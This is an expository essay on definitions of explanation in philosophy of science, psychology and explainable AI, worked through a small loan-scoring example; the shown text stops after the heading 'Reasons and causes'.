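# What Is an Explanation? Definitions in Philosophy, Psychology and Artificial Intelligence, and the Case for a General One

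## What are the parts of an explanation, and why is the word hard to define?

In everyday use, an explanation is an answer to a question about why or how something is so. People ask for explanations of crashes, illnesses, quarrels and rejected loan applications, and scientists treat finding explanations as one of the main aims of research. Three fields study explanation. Philosophers of science ask what makes a scientific explanation correct. Psychologists ask how people arrive at explanations and what they gain from them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods for explaining the outputs of artificial intelligence systems. These fields have no common definition. Depending on the author, an explanation is a logical derivation, a cause, a mental state, a conversation or the output of a piece of software. One definition that all three could use is that an explanation is a reason for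 an outcome, where an outcome is an event, a state or a system's output about which someone can ask why it came about. Testing this definition requires some vocabulary and an example small enough to work out by hand.

### Explanandum and explanans

A car overturns because one of its tyres blew out at high speed. The overturning is the *explanandum*, what needs explaining. The blow-out is the *explanans*, what someone offers to explain it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, used this example and adopted the two terms, which they derived from the Latin *explanare*. They applied both terms to sentences, so the explanandum was the sentence describing the phenomenon, "not that phenomenon itself". Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, used "explanandum" for both the sentence and the phenomenon. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable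 Systems* (2019) applied the term to computer systems and used it only for the phenomenon, which is simpler.

An explanandum can have more than one explanans. The blow-out explains why the car overturned, but so do the car's speed and the worn tread that made the tyre likely to fail. There is also no obvious place to stop explaining. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *Explanation and Cognition*, point out that why- and how-questions lead to further why- and how-questions. Someone explaining how the heart works will, under enough questioning, end up talking about fluid dynamics and even mental states.

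### Four things the word can name

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called words that hide a range of different things "suitcase words", and Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues count "explanation" among them in *Explaining Explaining*. Suppose a police officer investigates the overturned car. English speakers use "explanation" for four different things here: the fact that the tyre blew out, which overturned the car whether or not anyone learned of it; the sentence in the officer's report that states this fact; the officer's act of telling the owner; and the owner's state of mind once they grasp what happened.

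Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, separates the same four uses and tells them apart by joining two subjects under one verb. "The officer and the blow-out explained the crash" sounds like a joke, because the officer delivered information and the blow-out overturned a car. Craver also describes a neuroscience teacher, Jon, who lectures on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. Jon might persuade the class that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse. He would have communicated his claim, but it would be false, and the students would have only the illusion of understanding. Or he might give a flawless lecture in a language nobody in the room speaks. Neither lecture would change anything about the ions whose flow really produces the pulse. Craver concludes that the facts in the world set the standard for the other uses, so lectures, texts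 and mental pictures are good explanations partly to the extent that they get the actual causes right. It also seems natural to say that some phenomena have explanations that nobody will ever discover, which would be nonsense if every explanation needed someone to state or grasp it.

Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, had already argued against earlier versions of this view. Wright grants that "explain" appears to pass the joined-subjects test for ambiguity, but finds that it fails several others. For example, "that bank is not a bank" can be true because "bank" has two meanings, but "to explain is to not explain" cannot be true. In Wright's view, only people literally explain, and a fact "explains" only figuratively, as a car "refuses" to start. Hochstein, in *Dimensions of explanation*, takes a third position, that a scientific explanation is one complex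 thing that always has communicative, representational and worldly dimensions, so nobody has to choose among separate concepts.

This is partly a disagreement about the English word "explanation", and the four things remain distinct however it is settled. Wright accepts that a mechanism differs from a description of it, and that a good description has to get the mechanism right, but denies that the mechanism itself should be called an "explanation". A neutral term for the fact is a *reason why*, meaning a fact because of which an outcome came about, whether or not anyone had that fact in mind. Both Craver and Wright could agree that the blow-out is a reason why the car overturned.

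The choice of sense does matter when someone writes a definition, and AI researchers have chosen differently. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and the social sciences can teach the field, distinguishes the mental process of working out the causes, the product of that process, and the social process of passing the product on. He has no separate category for the bare fact in the world. *XAI Handbook* (2021) asks whether an explanation is an action, an outcome, a process or an object, and settles on the process. It calls the result of that process the explanans. A philosopher who says that an undiscovered cause explains a disease could therefore disagree with an engineer who follows the handbook about whether any explanation exists yet, even if they agree on every fact about the disease.

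### Why-questions, how-questions and contrasts

People also explain what a word means, how to bake a pie, and why their decisions were sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists these uses and notes that the philosophical theories were meant to cover, roughly, explanations of why things happen, not every use of the word. Those theories also assume that a set of claims can be accurate and still explain nothing, as when a field guide accurately describes a bird without explaining any of its features.

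A how-question asks what steps led to something, or how it works. The answer to "How did the car overturn?" might be that a tyre burst, one side suddenly dragged and the driver swerved. According to Miller, a person answers a how-question by imagining a change to the situation and checking whether the event would still happen, and answers a why-question by imagining other causes in place of the actual ones. Miller considers why-questions the hardest kind. In conversation the two kinds overlap, since a step in the process is often also a reason why the event happened.

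"Why" also has more than one sense. Miller reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics and for no purpose, whereas ball bearings are spherical because somebody wanted them to roll. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, gives the example of a man who gets up at seven because the milkman's clatter woke him. The clatter answers a question about the events that led to his rising, but not one about his motive, since he had none and got up from habit. The clatter is therefore a reason why he got up but not an *agent's reason*, a consideration in the light of which someone acted.

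Van Fraassen builds this into an account of why-questions, in which each question has three parts. The topic *P* is what the speaker takes to be so. The contrast-class *X* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation *R* fixes the sort of answer the speaker wants, such as a motive, a preceding event or a function. An answer then has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Anyone who gives this answer is committed to saying that *P* is true, that the other alternatives are false, that *A* is true, and that *A* is relevant in the sense that *R* fixes. A why-question can therefore rest on a false assumption. For example, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a certain disease if both of them have it.

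A good answer to a why-question depends on the *contrast*, the alternative the speaker has in mind. In van Fraassen's example, Eve's offer of an apple is relevant to why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, but explaining why he ate it rather than refusing it requires his motives. Miller gives the true answer "Because she was hot", which explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would account equally well for either. Speakers seldom state the contrast, and listeners usually infer it from tone and context, but a computer program that has to answer why-questions has less information to infer it from.

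### The loan example

A lender scores each applicant by a fixed rule:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments + 0 × years at current address

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 5. It records years at the address but gives them zero weight, so they never affect the score. One applicant earns 40,000 and has missed two payments. Her score is 2, so the lender refuses her.

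| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40,000 | 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 | refusal |
| Same income, one missed payment | 40,000 | 1 | 8 − 3 = 5 | approval |
| Higher income, two missed payments | 60,000 | 2 | 12 − 6 = 6 | approval |

The answer to "Why did the lender refuse her?" depends on what the person asking wants to know. If we compare her with the applicant who earns the same and missed one payment, the natural answer is her missed payments. If we compare her with the applicant who earns 60,000, the answer is her income, since both missed two payments. A clerk who wants to know how the decision followed from her file needs the rule itself, which gives her a 2 when she needed a 5. Someone who asks why another lender would have accepted her needs to know about this lender's policy, because the lender chose the passing score and she would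 have passed if it were 2. Someone who asks why missed payments lower the score so much needs to look at the past loans from which the lender derived the weights. If those records had led to a weight of 1 instead of 3, she would have scored 6.

All five answers are true, and each is about something that would have changed the decision if it had been different. Her years at the address do not belong on the list, because the score is 2 whether she has lived there for one year or twenty.

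A different kind of answer is that people who miss payments are bad risks and the bank is right to turn them down. This is a *justification*, a reason in favour of a decision, whether or not the decision was made for that reason. Freiesleben and König (2023) stress in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that justifications are good reasons for a decision, while explanations are the actual reasons. The two may coincide here, if the bank set its threshold with risk in mind, but a bank that copied its threshold from a competitor could offer the same justification.

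The lender's rule is a very small machine-learning model, a rule whose numbers a computer program has adjusted to fit recorded cases. Anyone can read its three weights, but large models contain billions of such numbers, few of which correspond to anything as simple as a missed payment. People call these models opaque, or black boxes, because someone can inspect every number and still not know why the model produced a particular output.

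Besides opacity, trouble comes from researchers who leave the explanandum unclear, which Freiesleben and König blame for much of the confusion in XAI. In the loan case, one might want to explain the model's prediction about the applicant, or the thing it predicts, namely whether people like her repay their loans. The weight of zero on years at the address shows that those years play no part in the prediction, but not whether people who stay longer at one address actually repay more reliably. The explanans varies as well. Some methods point to the model's inputs (roughly, the applicant's file), some to its training data (the past loans) and some to its internal parts (the weights).

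### Why the definition matters

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that she has not lived at her address for long enough. The letter is clear, she finds it believable, and it fits what she already thinks about banks. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines a good AI explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning her beliefs and knowledge, and the letter does well by that standard. By Freiesleben and König's standard, it is not an explanation at all, because it does not give the actual reason. Now suppose the bank sends her the formula and the arithmetic, which include every actual reason. If she cannot read the formula, the letter fails the definition in *XAI Handbook*, which requires that a description of the facts help a human being understand them.

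Credit law in the United States has its own test of an adequate explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must disclose its reasons, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The implementing rule, quoted in a banking forum thread titled *reg b adverse action*, requires specific principal reasons. It treats as insufficient a statement that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. "You scored 2 and needed 5" would therefore be insufficient, even though it is true and the refusal follows from it. Citing the missed payments would be much more likely to satisfy the rule. The legislative history of the 1976 amendments also lists a short residence in the area among the reasons that applicants would benefit from knowing,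 but such a reason would be false for this applicant, even though it is specific and familiar.

People who use the word in these different ways can argue without actually disagreeing. Nirenburg and colleagues accuse XAI researchers of changing the subject by redefining "explanation" as a rationale that an algorithm composes after the fact and that may have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. A researcher who defines explanation by its effect on the user may see no change of subject. Experiments with users will not settle the matter by themselves. Freiesleben and König distinguish what counts as an explanation from which explanations suit a given person. User studies can answer the second question, but a study that asks applicants to rate the bank's letters already assumes that the letters are explanations.

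## How have philosophers of science defined explanation?

The modern debate about scientific explanation began in 1948 with a definition of explanation as a kind of argument, and most later definitions started as responses to counterexamples. The examples often involve everyday objects, such as flagpoles and billiard balls, as well as planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, this is because most philosophers assume that everyday explanations have roughly the same structure as scientific ones but are less explicit.

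### Derivation from laws

If someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room, so its level sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This account combines facts about one thermometer with general laws about heat, and together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim took this to be the basic pattern of scientific explanation. In their schema, the explanans consists of statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, from which the explanandum E follows. They set four conditions:

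1. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them.
3. Observation or experiment must be able to test the explanans, at least in principle.
4. The sentences in the explanans must be true.

They considered requiring only strong evidence instead of truth. But then an account could be a correct explanation for years and stop being one when contrary evidence turned up, whereas people would normally say it had never been correct.

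Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological (DN) model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". Hempel's main reason for it was that such an argument shows that the phenomenon "was to be expected", which he thought was how an explanation lets us understand why something occurred. The model also suited philosophers who distrusted talk of causes. If "the knock caused the inkwell to tip over" means only that such knocks regularly have such results, then a definition in terms of laws already covers causes.

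On this view, explanation and prediction have the same form. If we find the premises after E has happened, we have an explanation, and if we derive E from them beforehand, we have a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone could have used it to predict the outcome. By this standard, the blow-out alone does not fully explain why the car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from it. A full explanation would add the car's speed, the state of the road and the relevant laws of mechanics.

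The philosopher Michael Scriven thought this demanded too much. If I knock the desk with my knee and the inkwell tips over, I can explain the mess without citing any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" tacitly claims that there is a law, and that everyday explanations are sketches of fuller arguments. According to *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon's (1989) history of the debate, Scriven held that a law can justify an explanation to someone who doubts it without being part of the explanation. Scriven's position fits better with how people use explanations, because many people who understand why the inkwell fell could not state the law, and some have no notion of a law of nature.

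It is also hard to say what a law is. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure", which is a law, with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which, if true, is true only by accident. We can deduce from the second sentence that a certain member is bald, but his seat on the board does not explain his baldness. Hempel never found a general test to distinguish the two kinds of sentence, and no later proposal has won general acceptance. The lender's scoring rule is hard to classify because it holds without exception, but the lender could change it tomorrow. Either the DN model doesn't apply to the refused loan, or "law" has to include company policy.

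A more serious problem is that an argument can meet all four conditions and explain nothing. Suppose that a 10-metre flagpole stands on level ground and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that just clears the top form a right-angled triangle:

tan 45° = height ÷ shadow

shadow = height ÷ tan 45° = 10 m ÷ 1 = 10 m

The premises are true, they include a law, the derivation needs that law, and the result explains why the shadow is 10 metres long. Now start from the shadow instead:

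height = shadow × tan 45° = 10 m × 1 = 10 m

This argument meets the conditions equally well, but the shadow's 10-metre length does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Salmon, who credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger, gives the usual diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

The loan rule works backwards in the same way. The applicant's score is 2 and her income is 40,000, so 2 = 8 − 3 × missed payments. This entails that she missed two payments, but her score is not the reason she missed them.

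Requiring the conditions to come before the outcome would not be enough to repair the model. It would exclude some bad cases, such as deducing a lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week later. Hempel considered such a requirement but declined to add it. Other bad cases would still satisfy it. A barometer falls before a storm, and if a storm always followed a sharp fall, the fall and this regularity would entail the storm. But the barometer's fall would not explain the storm, because low atmospheric pressure causes both.

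Irrelevant premises cause further trouble. Salmon's best-known example is a man called John Jones:

- All men who regularly take birth-control pills fail to become pregnant.
- John Jones is a man who regularly takes birth-control pills.
- Therefore John Jones fails to become pregnant.

The argument is valid and its premises are true. The generalisation has no exceptions, and anyone who denies that it is a law needs a principled reason. But Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Henry Kyburg's example of table salt that dissolves after a magician has "hexed" it has the same fault, since unhexed salt dissolves too. In Salmon's words, irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". The bank's misleading letter also includes an irrelevancy. Every applicant who scores below 5 and has lived at her address for under three years gets a refusal, but the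 time at her address makes no difference.

### Statistical relevance

Laws that give only probabilities raise a separate problem, because nobody can deduce the outcome of a single case from them. Hempel allowed an "inductive-statistical" explanation in such cases, provided the explanans made the outcome highly probable. If most people with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin, the penicillin can explain why a particular patient recovered.

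Scriven's counterexample was paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop it, and only about 25 per cent of them do. If we know that someone has untreated syphilis, we should predict that he will not get paresis, but if he does, the syphilis explains why.

Salmon responded in 1971 by asking whether a factor makes a difference to the probability of the outcome, instead of whether it makes the outcome probable. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if and only if

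P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B among members of A. For men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. For women they are relevant. Syphilis is relevant to paresis because the probability is about 25 per cent with it and zero without it.

Under this model, an explanation has three parts: the probability of the outcome in the whole population, a division of the population into groups with different probabilities, and the group to which the individual belongs. No further relevant factor may divide any of the groups. Salmon illustrated this with quick recovery from a streptococcus infection, where what matters is whether the patient took penicillin and whether the strain resists it. Here is the example with invented figures for 100 patients:

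| Patients | Number | Quick recoveries | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, non-resistant strain | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Treated, resistant strain | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Untreated, non-resistant strain | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Untreated, resistant strain | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Half of the patients recover quickly. Treated patients do so more often overall (47 of 70, compared with 3 of 30 untreated patients), but treatment makes no difference to patients with the resistant strain. The last three rows have the same probability of quick recovery, 0.1, so they form a single group. To explain why a patient recovered quickly, we give the overall probability of 0.5, the two groups' probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the group that patient belongs to.

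A patient in the 0.1 group who recovers quickly gets the same kind of explanation, and the same information explains why another patient in that group did not recover quickly. Salmon accepted this consequence. If a truly random coin lands heads nine times out of ten, only the bias and the toss influence the result, so citing them leaves nothing out, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Another response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with James Woodward, is that statistical theories explain only probabilities. They would explain why quick recovery is more common in one group than in another, but not why a particular patient recovered.

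The ban on further relevant factors is also very strict. A real patient's recovery depends on her immune system, her general health and the exact strain, so perhaps few cases outside quantum physics satisfy the definition.

The model handles some misleading correlations well. Suppose that people who have moved recently tend to miss more payments. Short residence is then statistically relevant to refusal among loan applicants as a whole, but it makes no difference among applicants with the same income and number of missed payments. Philosophers say that income and missed payments "screen off" residence from refusal. In the same way, atmospheric pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm.

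However, different causal structures can produce the same probabilities. If barometer readings somehow changed the pressure, and pressure caused storms, then pressure would still screen off the reading from the storm. We cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether pressure causes both the reading and the storm or the reading affects the storm through pressure, so a list of probabilities may not show which facts the outcome depended on.

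### Causal processes

By 1984 Salmon had given up on a purely statistical account and proposed the causal-mechanical model, in which an explanation traces the causal processes and interactions that led to an event, or describes those that make it up. A causal process is one that can carry a mark. If we scuff a baseball, the scuff travels with it through the air. If we change the shape of a moving shadow at one point, the change disappears unless we keep intervening, so a shadow is a "pseudo-process". An interaction is a meeting of two processes that changes both, such as a collision that dents two cars. On this model, the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, because light travels past the pole to the ground and no causal process runs from the shadow back to the pole.

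Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, argued that identifying causal processes and interactions is not enough to determine what is relevant to an explanation. Suppose that a billiard player strikes the cue ball with a chalked cue, and the cue ball hits the eight ball. Some chalk and some momentum pass from the cue to the cue ball and then to the eight ball through the same processes and interactions, but only the momentum helps explain how the eight ball moves. The same problem arises with the pills, an example Salmon had used against Hempel. Jones's pills dissolve and enter his bloodstream, which is as real a causal process as anything that happens when a woman takes them.

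Salmon later redefined causal processes as those that carry a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge. A billiard ball carries several of these, so the new definition still did not identify the one that matters to the outcome. In 1997 he conceded that an explanation needs both causal processes and statistical relevance. The combination may not be enough, since neither part reliably identifies which property of a process the outcome depends on.

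The model also excludes some good explanations. In Newton's theory of gravity, bodies act on each other at a distance, with no process in between. The model has trouble with omissions too. When the loan applicant missed payments, nothing travelled from her to her creditor, yet the missed payments are part of why the lender refused her.

In other cases, tracing processes produces too much information. Suppose a gas of around 6 × 10²³ molecules expands into a larger container and settles at a new pressure. Nobody could follow all the molecules, and even a complete record of their paths would leave out the important fact that almost any other set of paths would have led to the same pressure. Similarly, when a freeze raises the price of oranges, every purchase is a physical process, but whether buyers pay by cash or card makes no difference to the price.

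### Unification

Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, returned to the idea that explanations are derivations but denied that we can judge them one at a time. He built on Michael Friedman's suggestion that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Newton, for example, explained the motion of falling bodies and planets with one theory.

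In his version, Kitcher counts patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, together with instructions for filling the blanks and a statement of which lines are premises and which follow from others. One line he gives as an example is "Organisms homozygous for *A* develop *P*", where *A* is a gene variant, *P* is a trait, and "homozygous" means having two copies of the variant. The best set of derivations draws as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns should also be stringent, meaning that they tightly limit what can fill the blanks, since otherwise a single empty pattern could cover everything. Kitcher calls this set the "explanatory store" for a scientific community's beliefs, and a derivation is an acceptable explanation in that community if it belongs to the store.

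This account rules out explaining the flagpole's height by its shadow, because doing so would make our beliefs less unified. We normally explain the size of a thing, whether a tower, a star or an animal, by how it came into being and what has happened to it since. If we add a second pattern that derives heights from shadows, we have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we replace the usual pattern with the shadow pattern, we can no longer explain the sizes of objects that cast no shadow. The hexed salt explanation is ruled out in the same way, because chemistry already explains why both hexed and unhexed salt dissolve.

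Kitcher anticipated the reply that a single pattern based on objects' dispositions to cast shadows might cover everything. Even an unlit tower would cast a shadow if someone shone a light on it, a pane of glass would if someone painted it, and the gut of an embryo would if someone unrolled it and held it up to a lamp. Kitcher answered that this groups unrelated properties under one name, and that patterns may use only "projectable" predicates, those that we accept as a basis for generalising from observed cases to new ones. That seems right, but it means that the counting works only after we have decided which groupings are natural.

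The eclipse is harder for this account. Newton's laws let us derive the moon's position from its later positions as easily as from its earlier ones. A system of astronomy that always worked backwards in time would yield just as many conclusions from just as few patterns, so unification gives no obvious reason to prefer the usual direction.

Kitcher also reverses the usual order of explanation and causation. Most philosophers would say that the pole's height explains the shadow's length because it causes that length. Kitcher thinks that we regard the height as the cause because derivations in that direction belong to the explanatory store, and that individuals learn these causal judgments from their community. This view has the advantage of covering mathematical explanations, which don't involve causes.

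### Interventions

Woodward's interventionism starts from how experiments work. On this account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if the factors it cites had been different. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that does not affect Y except through X. The motive is practical, because people who know what would change an outcome know something about how to control it.

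This single test handles most of the earlier counterexamples:

- If we cut the flagpole down to 5 metres, the shadow shrinks to 5 metres. If we shorten the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip, the pole stays the same.
- If we push the barometer needle down by hand, no storm follows.
- If Jones stops taking the pills, he still does not become pregnant.
- If we wipe the chalk off the cue ball, the eight ball moves as before, but if we hit the cue ball more gently, the eight ball moves more slowly.

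In the loan case, the test counts the applicant's missed payments as part of the explanation and leaves out how long she has lived at her address. It also correctly rules out the score as an explanation of the missed payments. If a clerk typed in a score of 5 by hand, the lender would approve her, but she would still have missed two payments.

Interventionism does not require laws in the strict sense. A generalisation can explain if it continues to hold under some range of changes, even if it fails outside that range. The lender's rule meets this condition, as do many generalisations in biology, such as Mendel's rule that each of an organism's two variants of a gene has an even chance of entering a given egg or sperm cell. Mendel's rule has known exceptions, so it may not count as a law, but biologists regularly use it to explain things.

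Some philosophers object that the account is circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything else. Hempel would have found this disappointing, but it isn't a problem for someone who already understands what it is to change one thing and see what happens to another. Outcomes with more than one sufficient cause are a bigger problem. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has ever been bankrupt, and the applicant has been. Changing only her missed payments or only her bankruptcy would not reverse the refusal, so by the simple test neither explains it, though both seem to. Interventionists deal with this by asking whether the missed payments would make a difference if she had never been bankrupt, which requires considering more than one change at a time.

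### Mechanisms

From the 1990s, a group of philosophers known as the new mechanists defined an explanation as a description of a mechanism's parts, their activities, and how their organisation in space and time produces the outcome. For example, a randomised trial can show that a drug helps patients recover without showing how. Biologists who ask for the drug's mechanism of action want to know the steps between taking the drug and recovering. Laws play little part in the new mechanists' account, partly because the life sciences seem to have few of them.

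The action potential, the electrical pulse that the teacher Jon was lecturing about, is a standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the parts include the nerve cell's membrane, the channels in it and the ions on either side. The channels open and close, and the ions flow through them. The organisation is where the channels sit and the order in which they open and close. The parts cause changes in one another, but most mechanists say they make up the whole mechanism rather than cause it.

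Since the parts act on one another, the account needs some view of causation. Craver uses Woodward's. Stuart Glennan instead says, roughly, that one thing causes another when a mechanism connects them. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver proposed listing specific activities, such as pushing, attracting and repelling, and doubted that a general theory of causation would add much.

Mechanists also disagree with their critics about how much detail an explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's original model of the action potential gave a role to the opening and closing of channels but did not specify the molecules responsible. Craver considers the model a "mechanism sketch" that falls short of a full explanation. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, as the examples of the gas and the oranges suggest.

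Michael Strevens proposes that we start with all the physical influences on an event and remove or weaken whatever is not needed to entail that it happened, while making sure the derivation follows the causal order. To explain why a window broke, we keep the force of the rock but remove whatever affected only the pattern of the cracks. This approach keeps Hempel's idea of entailment and adds the causal direction that was missing in the flagpole example.

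It is also unclear what counts as a mechanism. Some explanations in biology depend on the overall shape of a network and not on what its particular parts do. Mechanists can call these networks mechanisms too, along with natural selection and much else, but broadening the term makes it less clear what makes an explanation mechanistic.

### Answers to why-questions

van Fraassen holds that an explanation is not an argument or a list of facts at all but an answer to a why-question, which consists of a topic, a contrast-class and a relevance relation. He thought that the traditional problems about direction arose because philosophers ignored the context in which people ask. In his view, the word "because" signals only that the answer is relevant in the way the question calls for.

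Van Fraassen uses a story to argue that the length of a shadow can explain the height of a tower if the context is right. A guest at a country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, explains the shadow by the tower's height, which is 175 feet because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old in the year he built it. A housemaid later tells the guest that the Chevalier had killed a maid he loved, and that he built the tower high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love. If she is right, the tower is that high because its shadow had to reach the terrace.

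Kitcher replies that the Chevalier's plan explains the tower's height, and that the shadow explains it only by giving us information about the plan. This seems correct, because if the Chevalier had miscalculated and the shadow had stopped short of the terrace, his plan would still explain the height, even though the shadow he wanted never existed. The story also gives us no reason to accept that the length of an ordinary flagpole's shadow explains the flagpole's height.

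Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In his example, there are a thousand alternatives, and the topic is one of ten that start with a probability of 9.9 per cent each. The answer leaves the topic at 9 per cent and every other alternative far below one per cent, so the topic stands out.

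To show how answers can be compared, van Fraassen describes a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admits both at about the same rate, but women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. When Janet fails to get in, "because she applied to history" is a better answer than "because she is a woman", since her sex makes no further difference once we know her department. He offers no formula for combining the three standards.

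The best-known objection comes from Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, who argue that his account lets almost anything explain almost anything. Kitcher later set out the argument in a few steps. Take any two true statements, such as A, "Paris is in France", and B, "the lender refused the applicant". Now build a why-question as follows:

- The topic is B.
- The contrast-class X contains B and not-B.
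- The relevance relation R holds between A and the pair ⟨B, X⟩, and between nothing else.

"Because Paris is in France" is now, by definition, the only direct answer to why the lender refused the applicant. Nothing in the formal definition of a why-question rules out such a relation. Kitcher and Salmon also give a less artificial case, in which someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and wants an answer in terms of the influence of the stars. A true description of the planets' positions would then count as relevant.

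Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this misreads van Fraassen, who wrote elsewhere in his book that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science sets the range of possible factors, and context selects among them, so anyone who accepts current science should reject the question about the stars instead of answering it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

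Kitcher and Salmon argue that restrictions of this kind would commit van Fraassen to the view that theories have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which he would not accept. Lloyd and Anderson think he needs no such commitment, because we can tell which relations are objective only by consulting the best available theories.

The reply works against astrology, but it doesn't explain why scientists treat the pole's height as relevant to the shadow and not the reverse. The three parts of a why-question can't settle that by themselves. Kitcher suggests keeping van Fraassen's framework and adding a separate account of which relevance relations are genuine. Interventionism could supply one, by counting a factor as relevant if changing it would change the decision. If the topic is the refusal and the contrast is the approval of someone with the same income, the answer is then the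 applicant's missed payments.

This combination does not mention understanding, whereas Peter Achinstein defines explaining as an act in which a speaker intends to make something understandable. The table compares what the seven main accounts take the explanans to be and what they require.

| Account | What the explanans is | Laws? | Causes? | A questioner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | True premises that entail the explanandum | Yes | Not as a separate requirement | No |
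| Statistical relevance | Probabilities for each relevant group, and the individual's group | Only probabilities | Not as a separate requirement | No |
| Causal-mechanical | The processes and interactions behind an event | No | Yes | No |
| Unificationist | Premises of a derivation in the most unified set | Broad generalisations | No | No, but relative to a community's beliefs |
| Interventionist | Factors whose alteration would change the outcome | No, only fairly stable generalisations | Yes | No |
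| Mechanistic | Parts, their activities and their organisation | No | Yes | No |
| Van Fraassen's | A true statement relevant to the topic and contrast-class | No | Only if the question calls for them | Yes |

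## How have psychologists defined explanation?

Unlike most philosophers of science, psychologists study explaining as something people do. They study which causes people pick out, what people say to whom, and when an explanation satisfies them. Psychologists are as interested in false explanations as in true ones. Their definitions follow from these interests, so an explanation may be a judgment about causes, a contribution to a conversation or a way of learning.

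### Attribution theory

The field grew out of research on how people explain one another's behaviour. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Nearly all the students described it as a story in which the shapes chased and fought each other. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), Heider argued that ordinary people have an untaught psychology, which traces behaviour to lasting features of people and their surroundings. For example, they might say that someone rowed across a lake because she is strong and tried hard, or because the wind was behind her. Heider treated intentional action as special because a person with a goal changes her means when something gets in the way. If the wind turns, the rower changes course and still arrives, whereas an empty boat goes wherever the wind takes it.

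Harold Kelley turned part of this into a procedure in 1967. He proposed that people attribute a behaviour to whatever it varies with, much as a scientist would, and that they use three kinds of information. Suppose we want to know why the lender refused the loan applicant:

- Consensus is whether others behave in the same way. Do other lenders refuse her too?
- Distinctiveness is whether the behaviour is special to this case. Does this lender accept most other applicants?
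- Consistency is whether the behaviour recurs. Does this lender refuse her every time she applies?

With some invented figures, the answers point to different causes:

| Other lenders who refuse her | Other applicants this lender refuses | Her applications this lender refuses | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 4 | The applicant |
| 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 4 | The lender |
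| 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 4 | The circumstances, such as a typing error |

If this lender refuses her every time but accepts other people, and other lenders accept her, the cause is the combination of applicant and lender. Perhaps she has missed payments and this lender is unusually strict about them.

Kelley's procedure resembles Salmon's statistical relevance model and has the same problem with the direction of causation. Its conclusion is also imprecise, since "something about the applicant" could mean her missed payments, her income or her address, and we would need further comparisons to tell which.

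### Reasons and causes

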